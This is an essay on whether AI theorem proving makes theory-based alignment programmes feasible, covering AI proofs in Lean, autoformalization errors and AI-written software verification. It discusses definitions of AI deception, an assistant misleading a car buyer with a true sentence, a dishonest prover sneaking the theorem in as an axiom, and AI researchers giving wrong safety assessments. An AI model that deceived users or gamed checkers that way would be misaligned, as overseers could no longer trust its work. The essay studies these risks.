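# AI-automated research and the odds of theory-heavy alignment moonshots

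## The claim and the four stages of a theory-based alignment programme

AI systems now prove theorems at the level of research mathematics. Some researchers conclude that programmes to make AI safe through new theory, which many people had dismissed as too slow, may become feasible before transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, including AI that can do most research without people.

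There is little doubt about the mathematical half of this claim. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets computers check mathematics. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). How much this helps with AI safety depends on what the safety programmes lack, and proofs are only part of that.

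### What the programmes hope to deliver

Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment failure as a system's outputs repeatedly steering decisions toward outcomes that nobody intended.

Most alignment work is experimental. Researchers train a model, look for bad behaviour and train it again. This testing finds failures, but it cannot show that none are left. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that evaluators spent months testing ChatGPT before its release, and users got round its safeguards within a day.

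A theory-heavy moonshot is an alignment programme that depends mainly on new theory and has a low chance of success but a very large payoff. For example, a proof that some very capable system will never turn against its users would be enormously valuable, but people might need decades to find one without AI help, if it exists.

Formal verification is the most developed of the tools. It means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that a system meets its specification, a precise written statement of what the system must or must not do. Testing gives a weaker guarantee. A compression program may restore a million test files correctly and still fail on the next one. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), recounts in *Lean* that early in 2026 an AI with no special training in theorem proving converted zlib, a compression library, into Lean and then proved the code correct for every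 possible input. Alignment researchers would like an equally strong guarantee about dangerous behaviour.

Alignment researchers care about what a system does outside the computer, but a proof about code covers only the code. This is why they are interested in world models, which are mathematical descriptions of a system's environment that predict the effects of its actions. Engineers have something similar for bridges, in the equations that give the stress on each beam when a lorry drives across. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, combines a world model with a specification and a verifier that produces the proof.

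Agent theory, also called agent foundations, is the study of what goals, beliefs and choices are for any agent. Hardly anyone thinks that a thermostat keeping a room at 20 degrees wants the room warm, but a cat scratching at the door does want to come in. It is surprisingly hard to say what the difference is, and harder still to say whether a neural network wants anything. Agent theorists hope for definitions solid enough that someone could check a claim about what a system's goal is.

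Other researchers want mathematical explanations of neural networks themselves. Training a modern AI system produces a vast collection of numbers rather than code written line by line, so proving a theorem about the system requires some account of what those numbers compute.

### The four stages

All of these programmes have to get through the same four stages:

1. finding the right concepts;
2. stating them as a precise problem or specification;
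3. proving or deriving the result;
4. connecting the result to a real trained system.

The four stages don't happen in strict order, since researchers who can't complete a proof often go back to fix a bad definition. But a programme needs all four, so its chance of success is the chance of the first stage times the chance of each later one, given that the earlier ones succeeded. With invented figures of 20% for the concepts, 50% for the specification, 10% for the proof and 30% for the connection to a real system, the overall chance is 0.3%. If AI made the proof certain, that chance would rise tenfold to 3%, and further improvement in the AI's ability to prove things would not raise it. With different figures the gain could be far larger or close to zero, so it matters where each programme is stuck.

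### One goal through all four stages

A company that wants to guarantee that its assistant never deceives its user must first define deception, and the existing definitions conflict.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. The paper adapts a scale from research on animals. A stick insect fools predators with its body and cannot stop doing so. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs to go out, then plays in the garden, has fooled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens doors. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will come to believe, and only this kind of deception is strategic. One can test the dog by seeing whether it still whines when the owner is plainly sceptical.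 If it does, habit is the better explanation. Researchers can run similar tests on a language model by varying its prompt, but Smith and colleagues think such tests are difficult at best, and that for current models there may be no determinate answer about what the model believes or intends.

Other researchers define deception without intent. In *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) count a signal as deceptive under three conditions: the receiver's response benefits or could benefit the sender, the response is reasonable given what the receiver now believes, and that belief differs from the sender's own. A shopping assistant that has learned to call everything "nearly sold out" because customers then buy could well be deceptive under this definition but merely acting out of habit under DeepMind's. Applying the definition still requires looking inside the system, because the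 third condition refers to what the sender believes. If the company picks the wrong concept at this stage, all its later theorems will be about something other than what it was worried about.

Say the company retreats to lying, which looks simpler, and writes down a rule. For every message *x* from the user and every sentence *s* in the reply,

P(*s* | *x*) ≥ 1/2,

where P is the probability that the assistant itself gives to *s* being true. The rule is precise, and it is a poor rendering of the goal. A buyer asks whether a used car has ever been in an accident, and the assistant, which knows that it has, replies that the last inspection found no faults. The sentence is true, so the rule allows it, and the buyer goes home with a false belief. Meanwhile a bedtime story about a dragon breaks the rule in its opening line, and an assistant that never answers anything obeys it perfectly. This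 difference between what a formal specification says and what people meant by it is the specification gap. It is not peculiar to deception. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that a ban on actions that harm a human would need formal definitions of both harm and causation, and neither is easy to supply.

Once the specification is written, somebody must prove that the assistant meets it. This can fail because the assistant doesn't meet it, because the proof is too hard, or because the only available proof needs assumptions so strong that the result lacks most of what the company wanted.

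Bengio and colleagues have made a serious attempt at such a goal. Their proposed system, the Scientist AI, contains a predictor that answers questions with probabilities. They call the predictor honest if its answers depend only on the data, its starting assumptions and the class of models it draws on, and never on the effects an answer would have. An honest predictor can still be mistaken. A guardrail blocks any output whose predicted risk of harm is too high, so a predictor could cause a disaster only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such coordinated patterns should be very rare among the predictors that training might produce by chance, and training does not push toward them because it never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. From this the paper derives an upper bound on the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor. The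 theorem assumes that dangerous predictors are rare and that the training process behaves well. The paper argues for both assumptions, but the theorem does not prove them.

The last stage is to show that the theorem applies to a real trained system. P(*s* | *x*), the symbol for the assistant's belief in the rule about lying, would correspond to some pattern among billions of learned numbers in a neural network. A researcher would have to find that pattern and show that it represents what the assistant believes. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks the labelled examples of honest and deceptive behaviour needed to test any such method. A prompt meant to make a model lie sometimes seems to change what the model believes, so its false answer is sincere. A model playing a deceitful character may simply be following instructions.

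The Scientist AI has a similar difficulty. Before training, a step called contextualization must turn raw text into statements and mark each one as a fact or only someone's claim. Bengio and colleagues list the step's requirements but give no finished algorithm for it. Their guarantee also depends on what the training data support, so it does not cover hazards that the data do not reveal.

### Three kinds of AI help

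AI can contribute to this work by proving statements it is given, translating informal statements into formal ones, or choosing what to work on. The evidence differs a great deal across these three tasks.

It is strongest for proving. A proof checker is a small program, such as the kernel of Lean, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so nobody has to trust the AI or read 17 million lines. Checkers can have bugs, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. Lean's developers responded by encouraging many independent checkers. The Riemann proof passed several, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one. But Alpöge and Claude did not have to work out what to prove, because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, where experts in number theory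 had vetted it. The first two of the four stages were therefore complete before the AI began.

Autoformalization does the translation, using AI to put informal mathematics or requirements into a language that a proof checker can read. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) stress in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* that the result must be faithful to the original's meaning. The proof checker Lean cannot check whether it is. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line rendering of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Lean accepts the rendering as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

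A false statement like that one is eventually noticed because no one can prove it. Statements that are too weak are more worrying. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum, which says that some point is at least as high as every other. If "some" and "every" are swapped, the claim becomes that for every point there is some point at least as high, which is true of any function because each point is as high as itself. A proof checker would pass it at once. A safety specification with the same kind of error would have a valid proof but guarantee nothing.

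Such slips are common. In tests reported in *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an AI agent translated 227 mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 198 of the translations (87.2%), but only 131 (57.7%) kept the meaning. General-purpose models given one attempt scored between 19.8% and 27.3%. Some versions of the agent ran on models from 2025, so newer systems may well do better. Mathematics is also the easy case, because an informal statement usually has one definite meaning. For software requirements, *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) does not require a single authoritative translation, because ordinary language is ambiguous. "Never deceive the user" is harder to translate than either, because people have not yet agreed on what deception is.

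Evidence is scarcest on choosing what to work on, which includes deciding which concept to try, which conjecture is worth proving and when to give up. The Riemann proof is a mixed case. By Alpöge's account, a person guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The question matters most for automated alignment research, in which AI systems propose, carry out or judge the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents worked on known faults, including deception, that public benchmarks could already score, but no benchmark scores the choice of a definition. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) class steering a body of research among the tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, so people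 could not reliably tell whether an AI was doing it well.

Some of the hopeful expect AI to improve at mathematics faster than at building better AI. Another, Vladimir_Nesov, argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that later AI systems could take up even badly incomplete research agendas. Taken far enough, handing work on in this way becomes deferral, which means leaving an unsolved alignment problem to later AI systems, so that safety depends on trusting them. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are among the doubters. They warn that AI systems doing research could produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments even without intending sabotage.

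## Mathematics: OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model on 372 open problems in mathematics. The release is unusually good evidence about stage 3, the proof, because OpenAI also disclosed how many problems the model had tried. It tried about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

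*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. That is about 230 full solutions, or 6% of the problems it tried.

The results were cheap to produce. Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reported that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and Leech and colleagues put its cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The Next Web reported that, a month earlier, OpenAI had spent millions of dollars running about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to settle a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

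Some of the problems were very well known. One manuscript concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The zeros still in question lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all have real part 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region at the edges of the strip. The model's 199-page proof rules out zeros with real part above 7/8. OpenAI did not get this proof with its standard procedure, so it probably took far more computing than average. The proof of the full hypothesis followed about six weeks later.

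OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Errors can spread because the manuscripts build on each other. For example, the manuscript that settles whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions depends on two other new results in the release.

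None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code, Xena notes. About 45% of the 722 did.

### How an AI prover and a proof checker work together

De Moura introduces Lean with an easy theorem, that the square of an odd number is odd. An AI system would prove it like this:

1. Someone writes the statement in Lean. A number *n* is odd if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = 2*k* + 1, and the theorem is that *n* × *n* is odd whenever *n* is. Where the proof should go, the writer puts the word "sorry", which is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, as overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* explains.
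2. The AI suggests a proof. It has to find a whole number that shows *n*² to be odd, and 2*k*² + 2*k* works, because (2*k* + 1)² = 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1 = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1.
3. Lean expands the suggestion into a full chain of elementary steps, and the kernel checks each one. If the AI had offered 2*k*² + *k* instead, Lean would have rejected it and displayed the equation that failed.
4. The AI uses the error message to try again, until the kernel accepts the proof and no "sorry" is left.

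A research theorem needs thousands of intermediate results, each of which can go through the same loop. Wrong guesses use up only computing time, so the AI can make many of them. It is unclear whether OpenAI's model worked this way. Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the company had not said whether the model wrote its proofs in one go and checked them afterwards, or went back and forth with Lean.

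A checked proof guarantees that the statement, as written in Lean, follows from Lean's axioms, even if nobody understands the argument, as long as the checker has no relevant bug. The day after the release, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that nearly all the proofs, including some that Lean had already accepted, had apparently not yet been understood by any human. The mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release*.

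The guarantee may not cover what a reader thinks it covers. For example, a careless or dishonest prover could add the theorem itself as an axiom and then "prove" it in one step. Comparator, a tool in Lean's package registry, guards against this. It takes the statement from one file and the proof from another, and the user lists the axioms the proof may use. It can also run a second, independent kernel.

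The Xena blog recommends four checks before anyone relies on Lean code: that the formal statement matches the informal one, that the code compiles, that it uses only the standard axioms, and that a second kernel also accepts the proof. Even compiling can be difficult. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the blog, ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

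But the first check needs a person more than the others do. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that the site's owners applied all four checks to their own 26 Lean files. Six different kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

### Autoformalization and a theorem that misses its meaning

To translate a theorem and its proof into Lean, an AI system usually starts by looking up each of the theorem's terms in Mathlib and defining any that Mathlib lacks. Then it writes the formal statement, splits the informal proof into small steps and proves them one at a time. It has to supply the details of any step that the original author called obvious.

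Buzzard had been working on a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when an Anthropic model finished one in September 2026, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). The model followed a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's proof, so it did not have to discover the argument. For smaller jobs, Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify a paper.

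It is easy to get the statement wrong and prove it anyway. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone wants to state that there are infinitely many of them. The usual way is to say that for every number *n* there is a prime *p* bigger than *n* such that *p* + 2 is also prime. Here is an attempt in Lean, with a proof:

```
theorem twin_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, n < p → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2) :=
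  ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩
```

The first two lines are the statement, and the third is the whole proof, which uses no facts about primes. The mistake is in the statement, which uses an arrow ("if … then") where it should use "and" (∧). As written, it requires only a number *p* such that, *if* *p* is bigger than *n*, then *p* and *p* + 2 are prime. Zero always works, because it is never bigger than *n*, and in logic an "if … then" statement with a false condition counts as true. The proof is correct, but the theorem has nothing to do with twin primes.

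A Lean expert would spot this in a few seconds. Spotting it is much harder when Mathlib lacks the definitions, because the statement alone can be very long. Xena describes an attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

Another example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom announced a checked proof of it in 2026, with about 5,600 lines of AI-written code defining its terms. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups on the list. He thinks Axiom's proof is itself the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly. This makes sense, because a wrong definition would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false. But a successful proof would not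 be evidence against a mistake like the twin-prime one.

The OpenAI release has a simpler version of the problem, in that some of the Lean code never states the paper's main theorem. Xena counts about 38 such cases among the 290 theorems with Lean code. One manuscript offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but anyone who read "comes with Lean code" as "verified" would be wrong about roughly one in eight of the 290 theorems.

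### Problems that people had already posed

People had posed the October problems earlier, often by decades, and the same is true of the problems solved since. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a late-1970s relative of the P versus NP problem, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, lists five October manuscripts that solve problems about random networks. He had worked hard on those problems in the 1990s and early 2000s and failed to solve them. In each case the problem was precisely stated, and experts could recognize an answer.

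Within that class, the model's range was wide. Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by trying enough cases. Most of the others were general proofs, the kind needed for a safety theorem about everything a system might do.

It is less clear how far the success extends to problems without checkable answers. Marcus suggests that the model could be a real step toward general intelligence or merely a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where computers can verify results. OpenAI's disclosures don't settle this. The company published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and it gave the model problems that others had already identified as important.

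### Whether AI invents fruitful concepts

OpenAI wanted answers to existing problems, so the release is a poor test of whether its model could pose good new ones. It does contain evidence about the objects and methods that mathematicians have to invent during a proof.

The best example is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that for a range of optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is intractable. Proofs in this area often encode a candidate answer as a long, redundant string, so that a few random checks will expose an invalid answer. The choice of code matters a great deal, and researchers favour a handful.

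Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for many years, read the manuscript on the night of its release. She found it so badly written that she needed AI help to read it. In messages that Aaronson, her husband, published, she described "a completely new bizarre code" with a strange recursive construction, unlike the two standard codes she compared it with. The code worked, though she still thought there might be a proof with a more natural one.

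There are other signs of originality. People had failed to answer the question about solutions in fractions because nobody could define the whole numbers inside the fractions with the right kind of formula. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's proof doesn't need such a definition. Aaronson points to a quantum computing problem that he and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, for which the model found the opposite of what most researchers expected. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in the 372 sets of results could use them to do all sorts of new things.

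Some of the evidence against comes from the same release. Leech and colleagues tentatively rate the zeta function result's originality as low. It includes a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but the manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The number theorist Frank Calegari was more impressed, and said nobody had imagined getting such a strong partial result without also getting the full Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Thomas Bloom gives a less flattering explanation of AI's surprises in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*. Commenting on an earlier OpenAI result, he wrote that AI often succeeds by using superhuman patience and a broad knowledge of technical methods to pursue approaches that a person might dismiss as a waste of time.

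Bloom's explanation fits much of the evidence, but it fits the new code in the Unique Games proof less well. It seems likely that AI now invents useful mathematical objects at least some of the time. But the code served a goal that Khot had set more than twenty years earlier, and whether the proof went through was a definite test of the code's usefulness.

Khot's own contribution was the conjecture itself, which nobody could check when he proposed it. It became important because researchers found that many separate questions depended on it. A good definition of deception or of a goal would have to be judged in much the same way, by whether it makes sense of cases that people care about. In Moshkovitz's guess about the future, people still do this part of the work. She imagines that mathematics could be "heavenly" for those with vision and creative ideas, which AI would help to check and carry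 out.

### From mathematical proofs to alignment theory

The record justifies a good deal of optimism about stage 3. A research programme that has stated its theorem precisely can now attempt a proof for perhaps a few hundred dollars. Proofs about software are an obvious place to start, because programs are already written in a formal language.

However, the programme needs one particular theorem, whereas OpenAI could publish whichever problems were solved. If alignment theorems were as hard as the problems on OpenAI's list, one attempt at each would fully solve about 6% of them. The real figure could be higher, since mathematicians had spent decades on many of the listed problems and few people have tried the alignment ones. It could also be lower, because some of the theorems alignment researchers hope for may be false. Whatever the figure was in October, it is probably rising. OpenAI's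 *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that a model whose training began on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September.

AI helps less with Stage 2. It greatly reduces the work of translating into Lean, but a person still has to check the translation, and the amount of checking varies enormously. The October result about the zeta function takes nine lines to state, because Mathlib already has the function's definition, while the Hodge conjecture takes more than 10,000. A theorem about honesty or harm would be closer to the Hodge conjecture, because no library defines its main terms. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI but warn that a badly run rush to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage. Alignment researchers would have even more reason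 to go slowly, because they often lack an agreed informal statement to compare the formal one with.

For stage 1, the most plausible benefit is indirect. Suppose a researcher proposes a definition of having a goal. An AI prover might show within hours that the definition implies every thermostat has a goal, or that no system could ever satisfy it. The researcher could then discard it instead of spending a year building on it. That could speed up the search for concepts considerably, even if people had to think of every candidate themselves. But someone has to make a candidate precise before the prover can test it, and well-posed problems are scarce in agent theory.

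## Formal verification of software: seL4 and the 123 libraries

Programmers have wanted proofs about their software for decades, but producing them has taken too much work for most projects. The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls what every other program on a machine can do. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, a million-line program would take more than 2,000 person-years.

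DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the practical value of such a proof in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). Engineers rebuilt the software of an unmanned helicopter around seL4, and in 2015 a team of professional attackers had six weeks to break in. They started with access to one part of the onboard computer and could not get from there to the flight controls. Much of the helicopter's code had no proof, but the kernel kept its programs apart, so a break-in in one did not spread. The failed attacks suggest that a small verified core can protect a lot of unverified code, though they don't show that the system is unbreakable.

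Formal verification began to take less work when AI learned to write proofs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early trial in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, completed many complex proof steps but still needed an expert to manage the project. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would change the economics of verification and increase the need for it. People could ask an AI to prove its code correct instead of reviewing the code themselves.

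### Turning tests into proofs

Ten months after Kleppmann's prediction, Anthropic and the company Theorem tried this on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse.

All 123 belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs and reports any that make it crash. To fuzz a library that reads XML files, for instance, someone writes a small test program that takes in some bytes, hands them to the library and exits. The project covered 239 of these test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For each one, Anthropic turned the result that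 the fuzzer hopes to see into a mathematical statement about the compiled program:

for every input *b* smaller than 64 MB, the program run on *b* exits normally.

Exiting normally rules out crashes, failed assertions (checks the programmer wrote into the code) and memory-safety errors, such as writing outside the memory set aside for some piece of data. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs, so no amount of fuzzing could try them all. A proof covers them all by reasoning about the code. Suppose a loop copies bytes into a space with room for 100, in positions 0 to 99. To prove that no input can make the loop write outside the space, it is enough to show that the position is below 100 for the first write, and that if it is below 100 for one write, it is below 100 for the next.

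Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked them. The proofs total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

Trying to write a proof also exposes bugs. If some input can push the position to 100, the second step of the argument cannot be proved, and that failure shows the programmer where to look. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML library. In these cases the proof applies to the patched code, so anyone still running the old version has no guarantee. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not prove correct.

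The work took a few weeks, and fifteen people signed the report. Even if all of them had worked on it full-time for six weeks, the total would be under two person-years, not counting the computing.

This makes the comparison with seL4 look better than it is. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification says in every case, whereas a library that never crashes could still return the wrong output for every input. Claude also did some work closer to seL4's, proving that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to the published standard for its data format.

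category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* offers a fairer comparison. It describes a single proof about blockchain software, which shows that any transaction the network accepts can pay its fees. In July 2025 the proof took people four weeks of work. A year later the developers estimated that AI agents could do more than 95% of it and bring the human time below one week. This saving is much smaller than the seL4 comparison suggests, perhaps because people still have to decide what to prove and check that it is the right thing.

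### What the proofs assume

The 239 proofs cover single-threaded programs that have all their library code built in and use a fixed amount of memory. The programs run on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V chip. Few people run these libraries on RISC-V, a fairly simple chip design. Anthropic acknowledges that most use x86 or ARM chips and a different version of the standard C library. A proof about the RISC-V program doesn't apply to the x86 or ARM program, because compiling the same source code for another chip produces different instructions.

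These limits may not last long. In mid-September 2026 the security company Zellic and its partner V12 began work on x86, which is considerably harder. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the example of a text-comparison function that takes 14 instructions in its RISC-V version and 316 in its x86 version. By the end of October the team had a proof that followed a complete x86 program from launch to exit. The theorem assumes one specific processor and no interference from outside the program. It also allows the program to crash during startup, before it reaches the code its author wrote.

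Other weaknesses lie in code that the proof doesn't cover. The proof for the Lean version of zlib guarantees that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. kirancodes.me describes how a Claude agent attacked that version with 105 million fuzzing runs over a weekend. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, which every compiled Lean program depends on. It also found a way to disable the program through an unverified file parser.

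Customers may not know which parts of verified software a proof covers. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) is part of a dispute that began when Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that uses formal verification. Cryspen accused its critics of bad faith and published a long reply about the method's strengths and limits.

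A more basic problem is that software can do the wrong thing without crashing. A banking app may show one customer another customer's statement and keep running normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. To prove that a program has no such bugs, someone has to state those rules explicitly.

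### A sorting program that returns nothing

A specification can easily leave something out. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers and writes this specification: in the output, no number is smaller than the one before it. An AI delivers a program with a proof that it meets the specification, and the checker accepts the proof. But the program ignores its input and always returns an empty list, which meets the specification because it contains no numbers that could be out of order.

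The developer adds a second condition, that the output must contain every number in the input and no others. Now the AI delivers a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, which meets this condition but drops one of the 3s. The developer has to require that each number appear exactly as many times in the output as in the input. The specification is then complete, meaning that every input has exactly one correct output.

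Nobody would ship the empty-list program, because everyone knows what sorting is. But in harder cases people find mistakes the same way the developer did, by thinking of a bad program that passes. The zlib property, on its own, also lets a bad program pass. If compression and decompression both leave every file unchanged, the original is still restored, so the property holds.

AI could help find such holes. A developer could ask it for the most useless program that provably meets the specification, and it would probably return the empty list within seconds. This only works if the developer can recognize a bad program by looking at it.

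People and AI now share the work of writing specifications. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the code behind the messaging app Signal. A person guided one AI agent in writing the specifications, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, which people have to trust. AI wrote the specifications, code and proofs for Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library, and people reviewed the specifications by hand.

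Both projects benefited from decades of earlier conceptual work. One property in the Signal proofs, forward secrecy, roughly means that someone who steals today's keys cannot use them to read yesterday's messages. Cryptographers had defined it long before any AI could prove it.

Benchmarks suggest that AI is also good at specifying small programs. In CLEVER, a benchmark for verified code, an AI has to turn a plain-language description of a task into a formal specification, then write a program that provably meets it. According to ScienceToStartup's summary of the results, Claude Code wrote specifications that the researchers considered arguably valid for 98.8% of the problems. Only 81.3% also passed the benchmark's own scoring, which tests whether a specification is equivalent to a reference version. So for about one problem in six, Claude's specification was defensible but did not match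 the reference.

### The step to AI safety

The software projects could base their specifications on existing material. Zlib and the cryptographic algorithms have published standards, and other projects used an existing program as the standard. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* mentions an AI agent from the company Harmonic that proved a faster version of a C arithmetic library equivalent to the original. Anthropic's project included an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python's behavior. OpenNET reports that the team tested the interpreter by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both it and the usual version of Python. The results matched in 99.95% of cases.

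A company that wants to prove its AI system does no harm has no published standard to check it against and no older system that it knows to be harmless. It could instead prove a general property, such as that the code never crashes, but this would do little to rule out harm. The code that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and it could do so flawlessly while the system explains how to poison a reservoir. Fonseca also describes a start-up, SF-Tensor, that is formalizing the language of Nvidia's chips so that it can prove the programs running on them correct. Such a proof could show that the chips perform the network's arithmetic correctly, but not that the system's output is harmless.

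Even with a good specification, proving that a trained network meets it would be harder than the same proof for a software library. When a loop in a library never writes outside its allotted memory, it is usually because a programmer added a check, and the proof can follow the programmer's reasoning. Nobody wrote the network to meet a specification, so there may be no reasoning to follow, and the network may not meet the specification.

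One response is to turn the network into an ordinary program. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the speaker describes software that analyzed a network trained to add numbers, wrote Python code for the method the network had learned, and used a verification tool to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. Addition also has an agreed specification, so the example does not address how to define harm.

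### Dickson's objections and the replies

The best-known critique of this approach is Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson mainly argues that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, a prover would need accurate models and data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. Dickson adds that engineers have understood these limits for decades, and finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them.

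Steve Omohundro, one of those advocates, replied in the comments on Dickson's post. He agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions. He argued that the known fundamental laws of physics already cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have formal models of their own fields. Another commenter answered that nobody could work out how water freezes under pressure from the fundamental laws alone. Engineers use approximations fitted to measurements, and these vary by application. The objection seems right about verification. Even a commenter who defended Omohundro's view of physics at length thought it was probably no help to formal verification. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't change this, because verification would still lack an accurate model of the world.

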